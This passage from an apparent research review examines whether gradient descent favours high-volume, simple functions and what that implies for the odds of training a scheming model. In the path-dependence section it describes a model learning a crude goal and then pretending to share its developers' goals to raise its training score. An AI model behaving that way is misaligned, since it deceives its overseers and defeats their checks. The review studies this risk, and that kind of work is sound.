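The researchers also built a network with no bias toward low or high frequencies. With random weights, it computed functions that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was useless in practice. A bias toward simplicity therefore depends on the network's design, and it may be common in successful networks because people kept the designs that worked.

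Matching a network's preferred complexity to the task seems to matter more than simplicity itself. On a task that required adding numbers and finding the remainder after division, ReLU networks learned the easiest version but failed to generalize on harder ones, despite perfect training scores. Some networks with other activations solved every version after the researchers tuned the size of the networks' internal values. In another experiment, each image showed a handwritten digit beside a colored band, and either one gave the correct answer. Networks with a strong simplicity bias relied on the color, while those with a moderate preference for complexity made better use of the digit, as the researchers intended. A prior that favors simple functions can thus favor an unintended solution when that solution is simpler, which matters on inputs unlike the training data.

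*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) similarly finds that simplicity bias is very effective on average but depends on design choices, especially the activation function, and does not suit every task.

### Transformers

Schemers, if they arise, are likely to be transformers or something similar, so the evidence from small ReLU networks is only indirectly relevant. *Neural Redshift* also tested an untrained GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers drew new random weights, gave the model one random token, and let it generate 100 more, always choosing the most likely next token. Across 1,000 sequences, the standard design produced fairly compressible text. Replacing its activation function with ReLU made the sequences simpler, while tanh and sine made them more complex, as in the smaller networks.

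*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) fed 10,000 random sequences at a time into untrained models built like GPT-2 and LLaMA-2. The models strongly tended to predict the same token whatever the input, and the tendency was stronger with longer inputs and larger models, up to 1.2 billion parameters. This tendency resembles the drift towards constant functions in deep ReLU networks.

More surprisingly, random initialization can disfavor functions that seem simple to people. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi et al., 2026) measures a function's sensitivity at a given input by counting the bits that would change the output if flipped. Parity, which indicates whether the number of 1s is even, has the highest possible sensitivity because every flip changes the output. The paper proves that, for long enough inputs, a randomly initialized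 transformer almost surely computes a function with many low-sensitivity inputs. The parameter settings that compute parity at such lengths therefore have a total volume of zero, even though suitable settings exist.

The same is true of the function that copies the first bit of its input. Its average sensitivity is low because only one bit matters, but that bit matters for every input, so no input has a sensitivity of zero. The proof concerns a single transformer that has to handle ever longer inputs with a minimum level of confidence, so it does not rule out copying the first bit at ordinary lengths. Both functions have very short descriptions but no volume at long lengths, which an upper bound on volume allows. By contrast, transformers reliably learn to output 1 when most of the input bits are 1s, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that this function has positive volume.

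Trained transformers also tend to learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs, an older kind of network for sequences. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) finds that this tendency helps transformers learn some functions despite errors in the input data but makes them fail on others.

### What "simple" means in these studies

The measures of complexity often give similar results for random networks, but they can give very different results for a particular function. The table compares a function that copies one bit of a string with one that computes the parity of all the bits.

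| Measure of complexity | Where it appears | Copying one bit | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the shortest program | The theoretical bound | Low | Low |
| Lempel-Ziv score | Valle Pérez and colleagues; Mingard, Rees and colleagues | Low | Intermediate |
| Balance between 0s and 1s in the output | Mingard, Skalse and colleagues | Highest possible | Highest possible |
| Frequency | *Neural Redshift* | Low | High |
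| Average sensitivity | Kövér and colleagues | Low | Highest possible |

Each of these measures the complexity of a complete input-output function, not of a goal. That function reflects a model's knowledge and reasoning as well as its goal. "Make paperclips" is short in English, but the function computed by a model that pursues this goal could be enormously complicated. Two models with equally short goals may also compute functions of very different complexity.

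Some of the measures would barely register scheming. Suppose a network decides whether to take a harmful action, and a schemer answers yes to one input in a million. The schemer is almost as simple as a network that always answers no when measured by the balance of its outputs, and its average sensitivity can also be close to zero. Neither measure reflects how much the network must compute to recognize those rare inputs. The length of the shortest program would reflect that computation, but it would also reflect everything else the model has learned, and nobody can calculate it.

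## Does gradient descent choose functions in proportion to their volume?

Nobody trains a useful network by drawing parameters at random, so a function's volume predicts the result of training only if SGD reaches large-volume functions more often than small-volume ones. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues measured how often SGD reaches a function and compared this to the function's posterior probability, which is its share of the random networks that fit the training data. For functions that SGD finds often, the two typically agreed to within a factor of ten.

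### A million training runs

In the main experiment, a network learned to tell odd digits from even ones in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons each. Mingard and colleagues trained it on 10,000 images until it labeled all of them correctly, then recorded its answers on 100 test images. They treated each string of 100 answers as a function, so there were 2^100 (about 10^30) possible functions. They repeated the procedure a million times from fresh random weights and counted how often each function appeared.

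Counting random networks in the same way would never finish, because almost none of them label 10,000 images correctly. The researchers instead estimated the count with a Gaussian process, the limit that random networks approach as their layers become very wide. A network's output is a sum of contributions from the neurons in its last hidden layer. If the weights are random and the layer is wide, this sum follows a bell curve, much as the total of many dice does. The outputs for several images follow a joint bell curve, and a formula based on the architecture gives the correlation between any two outputs.

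That lets us condition on the training labels with ordinary algebra. Suppose the outputs for two images each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. If the output for the first image is fixed at 1, the output for the second has mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.44, so it is positive 98% of the time. The same calculation with 10,000 training images gives a joint distribution for the 100 test outputs. Mingard and colleagues drew from this distribution a million times, turning positive outputs into 1s and the rest into 0s.

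### How well the two probabilities matched

Both methods produced 913 of the same strings, which made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process draws. The same few tens of strings accounted for 90% of each method's results. If every string were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 10^-30, and a million runs would be unlikely to repeat any string. SGD got 1.88% of the test images wrong on average, while the Gaussian process got 1.61% wrong.

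The 913 matching strings represent fewer than 913 independent agreements. A small number of hard images caused most of the mistakes, and the network misclassified different images almost independently, so a string's probability is roughly the product of separate probabilities for each image. If SGD and the Gaussian process agree on how often the hardest few images are misclassified, they will agree on most of the common strings.

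Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for photographs of clothing, film reviews and a small set of radar measurements, using several architectures. They usually trained between 10,000 and a million networks for each comparison. One convolutional network and its Gaussian process both produced the same function more than 99% of the time.

The details of training still mattered. With the optimizer Adam, a variant of SGD, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average test error on the digits from 1.13% to 2.67%. Making the learning rate four times as large at batch size 512 brought it down to 2.14%. These results used cross-entropy loss, which penalizes a network for giving the correct label a low probability. With squared-error loss, larger batches improved generalization instead. Four optimizers with the same batch size had these error rates under cross-entropy loss:

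| Optimizer | Average test error |
|---|---|
| RMSprop | 1.02% |
| Adadelta | 1.23% |
| Adam | 2.20% |
| Adagrad | 2.63% |

The posterior is the same in all four cases, so the differences come from the optimizers. Mingard and colleagues call these differences second-order because they are small compared with the gap between any of these networks and one that guesses at random. They distinguish the question of why networks generalize at all from that of how to make a network that already generalizes do a little better. Comparing schemers with aligned models could resemble either question, depending on how much their volumes differ. If the volumes differ by thousands of orders of magnitude, second-order effects are irrelevant, but if they are close, the choice of optimizer could decide which kind of model is more likely.

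### Where the evidence is weak

The Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks, and cross-entropy loss requires a further approximation that tends to underestimate probabilities. To correct for this, Mingard and colleagues multiplied all the estimates for each system by a constant, which was 3.6 for the digits but about 115,000 for the network trained on film reviews. That network's estimates are therefore a better guide to relative probabilities than to absolute ones.

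They checked the approximation on the small network with seven binary inputs described earlier. To estimate the true posterior, they drew the network's parameters 10 billion times and kept the draws that fitted 32 of the 128 inputs. SGD's frequencies were of the same order of magnitude as the true posterior for every target function they tried, although SGD with cross-entropy loss roughly doubled the probability of the most likely function. The cross-entropy approximation did much worse, badly underestimating the probabilities when the target was more complex. The agreement between SGD and the true posterior therefore supports the main claim better than the approximation does. But all the targets were fairly simple, because random draws would almost never fit a complicated one.

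A more serious limitation is that SGD reaches some functions too rarely for anyone to measure how often. Mingard and colleagues used only strings that appeared at least ten times to judge the match, so a million runs can test it over about five orders of magnitude, but the estimated posterior probabilities span hundreds of orders of magnitude. They could only conjecture that SGD follows the posterior over the rest of that range. Larger test sets make the problem worse, because doubling the size of the test set roughly squares the number of runs needed, from a million to a trillion.

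The agreement also depends on the posterior strongly favoring a few functions. With 20% of the training labels randomized, the functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process draws but only 24.3% of the training runs. SGD reached many functions with low posterior probability, and its average error was 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the Gaussian process. With only 1,000 correctly labeled training images, the functions the Gaussian process found accounted for about 40% of Adagrad's runs.

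Mingard and colleagues explain the usual match in terms of the loss landscape. If the low-loss region for one function is 10^20 times as large as the region for another, SGD probably reaches it from a much larger set of starting points too. When the regions are closer in size, other features of the landscape can matter more. They compare the effect of region size to RNA evolution, where the shapes that most random genetic sequences produce are also the ones evolution tends to find first.

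The match should also depend on initialization. These experiments started SGD from almost the same distribution that defined the prior, so they did not test what happens when the two distributions differ greatly. Mingard and colleagues also suspected that the correlation might disappear in the chaotic regime described earlier. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) treats initial weights as a source of bias separate from the architecture.

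The networks were also small by modern standards. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a sympathetic summary of this research, notes that retraining the largest models hundreds of thousands of times would be very expensive, so it is unclear whether the results hold at that scale.

### Strong and weak versions of the volume hypothesis

Scherlis and Belrose distinguish several claims that researchers call the volume hypothesis. The strong version is that training samples from the posterior, so two networks with the same loss and the same prior density are equally likely results, wherever they lie in parameter space. A weaker version is only that training divides probability among basins in proportion to their volume, where a basin is a region of parameter space from which gradient descent leads to the same low-loss area. Under this version, the distribution within a basin can be quite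 different from the posterior.

A loss with two parameters shows why they reject the strong version:

L = ½θ₁² + 2θ₂²

This is a bowl that curves four times as sharply in the θ₂ direction as in the θ₁ direction. If we draw both parameters from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and follow the gradient downhill in tiny steps, then after time t, θ₁ has shrunk by a factor of e^t and θ₂ by e^(4t). At t = 1, the standard deviations are 0.37 and 0.018, so the distribution is about 20 times as wide in the θ₁ direction as in the θ₂ direction. At t = 2, it is about 400 times as wide. The posterior, which is proportional to the prior density times exp(−L), is only 1.6 times as wide in the θ₁ direction.

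Now take the points (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.1), which both have a loss of 0.02. Their posterior densities differ by less than 2%. At t = 1, however, gradient descent has made the density at the first point about 2.6 million times that at the second. For a general quadratic loss ½θᵀHθ, where the matrix H holds the curvatures, the log densities are as follows, leaving out constants:

- Gradient descent after time t: −½θᵀexp(2Ht)θ
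- Posterior: −½θᵀ(I + H)θ

The exponential in the first expression makes training settle the steep directions long before the shallow ones.

Random noise could in principle fix this. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that if SGD's noise were constant and equally strong in every direction, SGD would behave like a particle jostled by heat, which samples from the posterior at the right temperature. Its chance of being in a particular minimum would then be proportional to the Bayesian evidence for that minimum, which depends on both volume and loss. In real networks, though, the noise is stronger in steeper directions. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), SGD with a constant learning rate ends up moving around near an optimum, and this approximates the posterior only with appropriate settings.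 Scherlis and Belrose add that even an algorithm with the right kind of noise would take unrealistically long to explore a deep network's parameter space.

The failure in the quadratic example would matter little for scheming unless schemers and aligned models shared a basin, in which case training could favor whichever kind lay along the shallow directions.

If a basin includes every starting point from which training leads to a given low-loss area, then the basin version of the hypothesis is true almost by definition for training without noise. The chance of ending up in that area is the chance of starting in its basin. It is still uncertain whether a large low-loss area also has a large basin, as the landscape picture suggests. Scherlis and Belrose's volume estimator measures the low-loss area around a trained network, which isn't enough to answer this. They suggest that future work could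 estimate the volume of the starting points that lead to a given behavior, which would be almost exactly the probability that SGD produces it.

They also propose a version that does not mention basins. Let A and B be two low-loss regions, such as the schemers and the aligned models, and let μ be the initialization distribution. Write d_A for the average factor by which training has changed the probability density in A, and d_B for the same factor in B. Then

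log [P(A) / P(B)] = log [μ(A) / μ(B)] + log [d_A / d_B]

Before training, d_A and d_B are both 1, so only the volumes matter. Under the strong hypothesis, the ratio of d_A to d_B is still 1 at the end of training if the two regions have the same loss. Scherlis and Belrose find a weaker version more reasonable, in which the volume term only has to stay larger than the density term. If schemers had 10^1000 times the volume of aligned models, training would have to favor aligned models more than 10^1000-fold to reverse the outcome. A tenfold preference would be enough if schemers had only five times the volume, and a discrepancy of that size would be hard to notice in the comparison by Mingard and colleagues.

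### Why adaptive optimizers might generalize worse

Adaptive optimizers such as Adam and Adagrad adjust the step size separately for each parameter. They often reduce the loss faster than plain SGD but generalize worse. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the volume hypothesis could explain this. They treat adaptive optimizers as rough versions of natural gradient descent, which measures a step by how much it changes the network's outputs rather than its parameters. A simple function may fill an enormous region of parameter space, but moving around inside that region barely changes the outputs, so the region's size matters much less. An adaptive optimizer would therefore benefit less from the parameter-function map's bias toward simple functions. By contrast, sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for flat regions, generalizes better but trains more slowly.

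Scherlis and Belrose do not test this explanation, and the results on handwritten digits give it little support. With squared-error loss, Adagrad had a slightly lower test error than plain SGD (1.53% against 1.88%), but it also trained for another 64 epochs (passes through the data) after it had stopped making mistakes on the training data. The two optimizers with the lowest errors in the table, RMSprop and Adadelta, are also adaptive.

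### When early training decides the outcome

Path dependence, where what a network learns early in training determines what it becomes later, is the main reason volume could mislead us about scheming. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* gives the example of a network that can develop one of two incompatible features, one associated with deceptive alignment and the other with corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction. Each is easier to learn after a different earlier feature, so whichever earlier feature appears first can settle the outcome. Even if training would eventually move the network from one outcome to the other, developers might stop before then. If early features nearly always led to corrigibility, knowing that schemers fill most of the low-loss volume would not help much in predicting what training produces.

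This could happen, for example, if early features remove the gradient that would have produced an alternative. A model might learn to pursue its developers' goals before it is capable of scheming. By the time it could scheme, it would already score well, so there would be little gradient toward different goals. The order of learning could also favor schemers. A model might first learn a crude goal that only partly matches what its developers want, and then learn enough about training to see that pretending to share their goals would serve its own. Pretending might then raise its score faster than gradually correcting the goal would.

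In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger therefore compares the simplicity of the possible models if path dependence is low. If it is high, he asks how many changes training would have to make to reach each kind of model, and how much each change would improve performance. A path that requires many changes is less likely because more things have to go a particular way. Gradient descent also favors changes that improve performance quickly.

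His evidence for high path dependence included several copies of the language model BERT that researchers had fine-tuned on the same data. Some pairs generalized alike, while others behaved very differently on new tasks. Reinforcement learning can also succeed in one run and fail completely in another with the same setup. As evidence for low path dependence, he cited the work of Mingard and colleagues and also "grokking", in which a network trained on arithmetic spends a long time on solutions that don't generalize before switching to an exact algorithm. A commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* added that language models of many sizes develop induction heads, components that help them continue repeated patterns, at about the same stage of training.

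However, differences between runs are not in themselves evidence against volume. If two functions had posterior probabilities of 60% and 40%, and SGD reached them in 60% and 40% of runs, volume would predict the frequencies perfectly even though the starting weights determined each result. The digit experiment was of this kind, with different runs ending at different strings. Conversely, if every run ended at the same low-volume function, volume would predict the results poorly. Volume is misleading only if the training path shifts the frequencies away from the posterior. Even when almost every random start leads to the same kind of model, a small deliberate change early in training might still produce a different kind.

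Reinforcement learning poses a further problem because the posterior P(f|S) assumes a fixed training set S, while a reinforcement learner's own actions help determine the data it learns from. Two runs that differ slightly at first can end up with different data, and then no single posterior describes them both. Strong path dependence could help developers, though. If goals settle early, developers can learn something about the final model by checking for scheming halfway through training, and an early intervention is more likely to last. With low path dependence, a late reorganization of the network could make the check's result outdated and reverse the intervention's effect.

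*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) measured how small changes to a network's starting parameters affect its final ones, using a network with 4,810 parameters trained on small images of handwritten digits. Training preserved these changes almost exactly in about 3,000 independent directions, magnified them in roughly 500, and shrank them in about 750. The 3,000 directions were similar for different random starts, and even when the training labels were shuffled, but they almost entirely disappeared when the training images were random noise.

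Moving the trained network along one of these 3,000 directions had almost no effect on its answers to ordinary test images, but on images of random noise it had about as much effect as moving along any other direction. Behavior far outside the training data can therefore depend on initial values that training never changed. A volume count can handle this dependence well, because when the data don't constrain a direction, SGD and the posterior both leave it roughly as it was at initialization. The magnified directions are a greater concern because small early differences grow along them.

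Belrose and Scherlis partly repeated the analysis on a network more than ten times larger, but the method quickly becomes impractical as networks grow because it requires a table with one entry for every pair of parameters. That table has about 23 million entries for their small network and would have nearly 10^15 for a language model the size of Pythia 31M.

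## Do randomly sampled networks generalize as well as trained ones?

Researchers can skip the Gaussian process on small tasks and draw real networks at random until one fits the training data, which they call guess and check. This shows whether a typical network that fits the data does as well on new examples as a trained one, though not how often SGD finds each function. The experimental results conflict. Trained networks do clearly better when the network is wide and the training set is tiny, while random sampling has done better only in fairly narrow networks.

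### Guessing until a network fits

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues reported that guess and check generalized about as well as SGD and much better than linear models. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 parameters, to tell two kinds of image apart after seeing between 2 and 32 examples. For guess and check, they drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and kept any network that labeled all the training images correctly. These networks could have generalized badly, because LeNet is large enough to get every training image right and 10,000 test images wrong. The researchers used the volume hypothesis to explain why they generalized well.

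However, they compared only networks with similar training losses. In *Loss landscape is all you need*, the slides for a talk on this work, they acknowledged that SGD would do "much much better" without this restriction, because most of the guessed networks had higher losses.

Cross-entropy loss is hard to compare between networks that classify every example correctly, because it depends on the scale of their weights. Multiplying one layer's weights by ten makes a ReLU network's outputs ten times as large. The predicted labels stay the same, but the loss falls because it is lower when correct predictions are more confident. Chiang and colleagues therefore rescaled each layer's weights to a standard size before calculating the loss.

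Guess and check quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows. A function chosen at random would match 32 two-way labels once in about 4.3 billion tries, and 600 ten-way labels once in 10^600. For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues switched to other methods that use no gradients, such as changing one parameter at a time and keeping the improvements. These also generalized about as well as SGD. But a search that builds on earlier guesses doesn't sample by volume, and they noted that these results do not directly support the volume hypothesis.

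### A handicap for SGD

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) found that the original comparison put SGD at a disadvantage by using starting weights between −1 and 1, which are unusually large for this network. Large weights produce large outputs, so as soon as SGD gets every training label right, the loss is tiny, the gradients almost vanish and learning practically stops. The boundary between the two classes then stays close to some of the training images, so similar new images can easily fall on the wrong side.

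They repeated the test with 2,000 networks per method, each of which learned to distinguish zeros from sevens using 16 images. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With Kaiming initialization, a standard method that scales weights to each layer's size, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because the scale of a ReLU network's weights doesn't affect its labels.

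The comparison may be unfair because SGD keeps lowering the loss after its last mistake, while guess and check stops at the first network that makes none. Peleg and Hein partly addressed this by stopping SGD after a single pass through the data, when its losses were similar to those of the guessed networks. SGD still generalized better at the same loss. They also started SGD from guessed networks. Although these networks already fit the training data perfectly, training improved nearly all of them on new images, and they ended up about as good as networks trained from ordinary starting points. Peleg and Hein conclude that the networks that generalize as well as SGD's fill only a small part of the volume that fits the data.

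Chiang and colleagues also reported that guess and check improved in wider networks. Peleg and Hein attribute this to how Chiang's group normalized the loss. The group divided by the size of the weights, which works for networks with the same architecture but distorts comparisons between different widths. Peleg and Hein divided by an estimate of how sharply the output can change with the input, which relates the loss to the distance between the training images and the class boundary. With this normalization, guess and check got worse with width at a fixed loss. Since the choice of normalization could reverse the result, Peleg and Hein based their main conclusions on plain test accuracy.

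By that measure, widening the network improved SGD but barely changed guess and check or the chance that a random network fitted the data. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD, which found solutions with larger margins around the training images. Extra layers made guess and check worse and either hurt SGD or made no difference to it, which suggests that the architecture caused the decline. These patterns appeared in LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network. But every task had only two classes and at most 32 training examples. Peleg and Hein expect deeper networks to do better with more data, even under random sampling.

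### Treating weights as atoms

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, reached the opposite conclusion with methods from molecular simulation. They treated each parameter as the position of an atom and the training loss as the energy of the system. Entropy is then the logarithm of the parameter volume that has a given training loss and test score. At each training loss, they found the test score with the most volume and compared it to the average score of networks that SGD had trained to the same loss. For the spiral task, they used the volume-weighted average score instead of the score with the most volume.

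| Task | Training examples | Parameters | High-volume networks compared with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on two spirals | 40 | 116 in the smallest network | Better |
| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | Better |
| Handwritten digits | 250 | 362 | Better |
| Photographs of deer and frogs | 2,500 | 43,604 | Better |
| Electronic properties of polymers | About 450 | 38,501 | Slightly better or equal |

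On the handwritten digits, the high-volume networks had a test accuracy of about 76% at a training loss of 0.04, compared with 68% for SGD. To check this, Yang and colleagues ran an ordinary molecular simulation at low temperature, which should slowly drift towards the states with the most volume. Its test accuracy rose towards 76%. Accuracy still rose when they included only moments with a training loss between 0.040 and 0.041, so a falling loss could not explain the rise.

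SGD may have been easy to beat on this task. Yang and colleagues tuned its learning rate and batch size, but the network had only two channels in each convolutional layer and 362 parameters, which may make good solutions hard for SGD to find. The binary networks that Pakman and colleagues trained with SGD are hundreds of times larger and scored between 77% and 84% after training on 300 images.

The advantage of high-volume networks shrank as networks got wider. On a version of the spiral task with 250 training points and numerical answers, the advantage was clear at a width of 30 neurons and gone at 1,000 (about a million parameters). Yang and colleagues used Adam for that comparison because plain SGD did much worse. They saw a similar trend for house prices, digits and polymers. In the widest networks, random sampling was about as good as gradient training.

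### How the Wang-Landau algorithm counts networks

Pakman and colleagues wanted to test larger training sets than guess and check can handle. They used networks whose weights can only be −1 or +1, so they could measure volume by counting networks. Their smallest network has 75,958 weights, which gives 2^75,958 possible networks. Let g(A, Q) be the number of networks that get A training images and Q test images right. When A is the total number of training images, the Q with the largest g(A, Q) is the test score that random sampling would almost always produce.

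The Wang-Landau algorithm estimates g without listing the networks. Physicists developed it in 2001 to count the states of a physical system at each energy. It groups together all networks with the same A and roughly the same Q, then walks randomly from network to network, making the groups it has visited most often harder to enter again.

1. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every group, set a visit counter to 0 for every group, and set a factor f to about 2.718.
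2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights of the current network, usually between three and nine, and find the new network's group by testing it on all the images.
3. Move to the new network with probability g(old group)/g(new group), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise stay put.
4. Add one to the visit counter of the group where the walk now is, and multiply that group's g by f.
5. When the visits are roughly even across groups, for example when even the least visited group has at least 80% of the average, reset the counters and replace f with its square root.
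6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until f is almost exactly 1.

If the walk visits each group equally often, that is a sign that the estimates are right. Suppose one group contains 1,000 networks, another contains 10, and each step proposes one of the 1,010 at random. A walk that accepted every proposal would spend 99% of its time in the large group. If the estimates of g have the correct ratio of 100 to 1, the walk accepts one in a hundred proposals to move from the small group to the large one, and it spends equal time in both. If the estimate for the large group is too low, the walk spends too long there, and each visit raises the estimate. Large values of f produce rough estimates quickly, and smaller values refine them.

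To save time, Pakman and colleagues counted only networks with at most five training mistakes and with test accuracies in a range ten percentage points wide, which they chose by trial and error to contain the peak. They divided this range into overlapping sections, ran a separate walk in each, and occasionally let neighboring walks swap networks. They then shifted the resulting curves up or down until the overlapping parts matched. This gives only the relative sizes of the groups. The longest calculation took 645 hours, with close to a billion steps per walk.

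### The gap with more training data

With the smallest network and 30 MNIST images, random sampling scored 28.5% on new images, compared with 55.9% for SGD. With 600 images, random sampling scored 75.0% and SGD 81.7%. The table gives SGD's lead in percentage points for all three networks on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing photographs. The deeper network has an extra convolutional layer, and the wider one has twice as many neurons in its hidden layer.

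| Dataset and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

SGD's lead shrank mostly between 30 and 300 images. From 300 to 600, it shrank in three cases and grew by about one point or less in the other three. Those increases may be noise, because SGD's scores often varied by several points between runs. Still, the table gives little reason to expect the lead to reach zero soon after 600 images.

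Part of the narrowing also comes from measuring the lead in percentage points, because that gap tends to shrink as both methods get closer to 100% accuracy. On MNIST with the base network, random sampling made 1.6 times as many mistakes as SGD with 30 images and 1.4 times as many with 600. But compared with gradient descent that used the whole training set at every step, which scored 88.5% with 600 images, the ratio rose from 1.7 to 2.2. Whether the advantage of gradient learning shrinks with more data therefore depends on the measure and the training method.

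A small difference in accuracy can also correspond to an enormous difference in volume, because the counts fall off very quickly on either side of the peak. The peak became sharper with more data in every case. So although SGD's networks scored closer to the random ones as the training set grew, a lead of the same size put them in a rarer part of the space. By the two-part equation from the previous section, training must have strongly favored these networks to make up for their small volume.

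Pakman and colleagues think the earlier studies disagree because they used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples, and Yang and colleagues generally used more. But one of the tasks where Yang and colleagues found a clear advantage for random sampling had only 40 training points, and another had 250. Pakman and colleagues found that SGD still generalized much better even with 300 images.

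Width may explain more of the disagreement. Peleg and Hein found that SGD benefited from width while guess and check did not, and Yang and colleagues found that random sampling lost its advantage in wider networks. In five of the six comparisons by Pakman and colleagues, SGD's lead was larger in the wider network than in the base network, although random sampling generally improved with width too. Width can't be the whole explanation either. The infinitely wide Gaussian process that Mingard and colleagues used made slightly fewer mistakes than SGD after 10,000 images, which fits the data-size explanation better.

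### Why random networks can generalize at all

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel et al., 2024) proves that guess and check generalizes well if random networks compute the correct function often enough. If that function has prior probability p, guess and check needs at most 1/p guesses on average, because the correct function always fits the training data. It is effectively choosing from a list of about 1/p functions that it could have drawn before seeing any data.

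A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs has a probability of (1 − ε)^N of getting N random training examples right. If N is large enough, probably none of the bad functions on the list will survive. The theorem guarantees an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ when

N > [−ln p + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε

For example, if p is 2^−1000, or about one in 10^301, about 7,000 examples are enough for an error below 10% with 95% probability. Guess and check could never find such a network in practice, but the theorem still applies to the network it would find. Halving p adds only about seven examples, because the number needed depends on the logarithm of p.

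A simple function can have a fairly high p because, as in the two-weight network, it leaves many parameters unused. Take a network with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and one output, where each weight is equally likely to have any of four values, including zero. Suppose a "teacher" network with only 10 hidden neurons computes the correct function. The large network can copy the teacher by matching its 1,010 weights and setting the outgoing weights of the other 990 neurons to zero. That fixes 2,000 of its 101,000 weights, and the remaining 99,000 can have any value. So p is at least 4^−2000, and the number of examples needed depends on those 2,000 weights rather than on all 101,000.

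The proof assumes that a narrow teacher exists, which is hard to check for real data. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small the teacher would have to be for their bound to explain the performance of ResNet50, an image classifier that mislabels about 25% of photographs in the ImageNet collection. The teacher could have only about 159,000 parameters, with a twentieth of ResNet50's channels in each layer. They think a teacher this small could still compute complex functions, but nobody has found one that labels the photographs correctly, and ordinary training might not find it even if it exists.

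The theorem applies to random sampling, not SGD. But it also implies that, among networks that fit the training data, the share of volume taken up by those that generalize badly shrinks exponentially as the data grow. A training method that generalizes badly would have to strongly favor this tiny region. The region is not empty, since it contains the deliberately bad networks described earlier, but ordinary SGD seems to avoid it.

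*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* limits this reassurance by proving that guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider, until gradient descent is better. The proof is for matrix factorization, in which the learner tries to reconstruct a large table of numbers from limited information by multiplying several matrices together. If the matrices are random and very wide, the entries of their product are almost independent, so a product that gets some entries right is hardly more likely to get the rest right. Using many matrices, as in the deep networks described earlier, tends to make the rows of the product nearly proportional to one another, which helps when the true table has a similarly simple structure.

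This is compatible with the theorem about narrow teachers. In the example above, every extra hidden neuron adds an outgoing weight that has to be zero, which lowers p and weakens the guarantee. For a fixed amount of data, the guarantee becomes useless if the network is wide enough.

### Does volume explain anything?

Pakman and colleagues see the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. They also object that it is either a tautology or ill-defined as a basic explanation. Two worlds could have the same training images and labels but follow different rules on all other images. The same random networks would fit the data in both worlds, with the same volumes, so networks that generalize well in one may generalize badly in the other. The hypothesis therefore amounts to simplicity bias plus the assumption that the world is suitably simple.

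The argument of Buzaglo and colleagues explains more than the volume hypothesis does, because it derives the probability of the correct function from the number of weights that function leaves free. The volume hypothesis still makes a testable prediction, that random sampling will do about as well as SGD, and this prediction failed when Peleg and Hein tested it. The objection that the hypothesis explains little matters more when it is applied to scheming. Aligned models having more volume than schemers would not explain why training produces aligned models unless we also knew why they have more, for example from a count of free parameters.

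### From small binary networks to language models

The largest network in the Wang-Landau experiments has 151,862 weights, about a millionth as many as a language model with 150 billion parameters. Pakman and colleagues say they aimed to isolate geometric effects, not to model large-scale training. Some of the differences between their experiments and large-scale training could change the result.

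Binary weights can't be zero, so the networks can't switch off a spare neuron by zeroing its outgoing weights, which is the method used in the proof about narrow teachers. They can sometimes make the neuron inactive in other ways, but the restriction might still make simple functions less common among random binary networks than among ordinary ones.

Binary weights also complicate gradient descent, which works by making small changes to the weights. Pakman and colleagues used the Adam optimizer with BinaryConnect, which keeps an adjustable decimal version of each weight but uses only its sign to compute the network's output. The SGD scores come from this method, and an ordinary network trained on the same images might have a larger or smaller lead over random sampling.

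Language models also don't usually fit their training data perfectly, since the same text can continue in many ways. The natural comparison for them is with the softer posterior, which gives more weight to networks with lower loss. Yang and colleagues came closer to this by comparing networks at equal loss. Their polymer experiment included a transformer pretrained on about five million polymer descriptions, but they kept it fixed and sampled only the small network that turned its output into a prediction.

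If the downward trend continued to much larger training sets, random sampling might eventually match SGD's test accuracy. The question of scheming would still be open, because all of these experiments tested the networks on new examples of the same kind as the training data. Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem also covers only such examples, so a schemer that does well on them would not count as one of the bad networks whose volume shrinks as the data grow.

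## How is the volume around a trained network measured?

Random sampling of parameters can find any network that fits the data, but for a language model it would take far too long. A faster approach starts from a trained network and measures how far its parameters can move before its behavior changes. This gives the local volume, the size of the connected region around the network in which behavior stays nearly the same.

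### Walking away from a trained network

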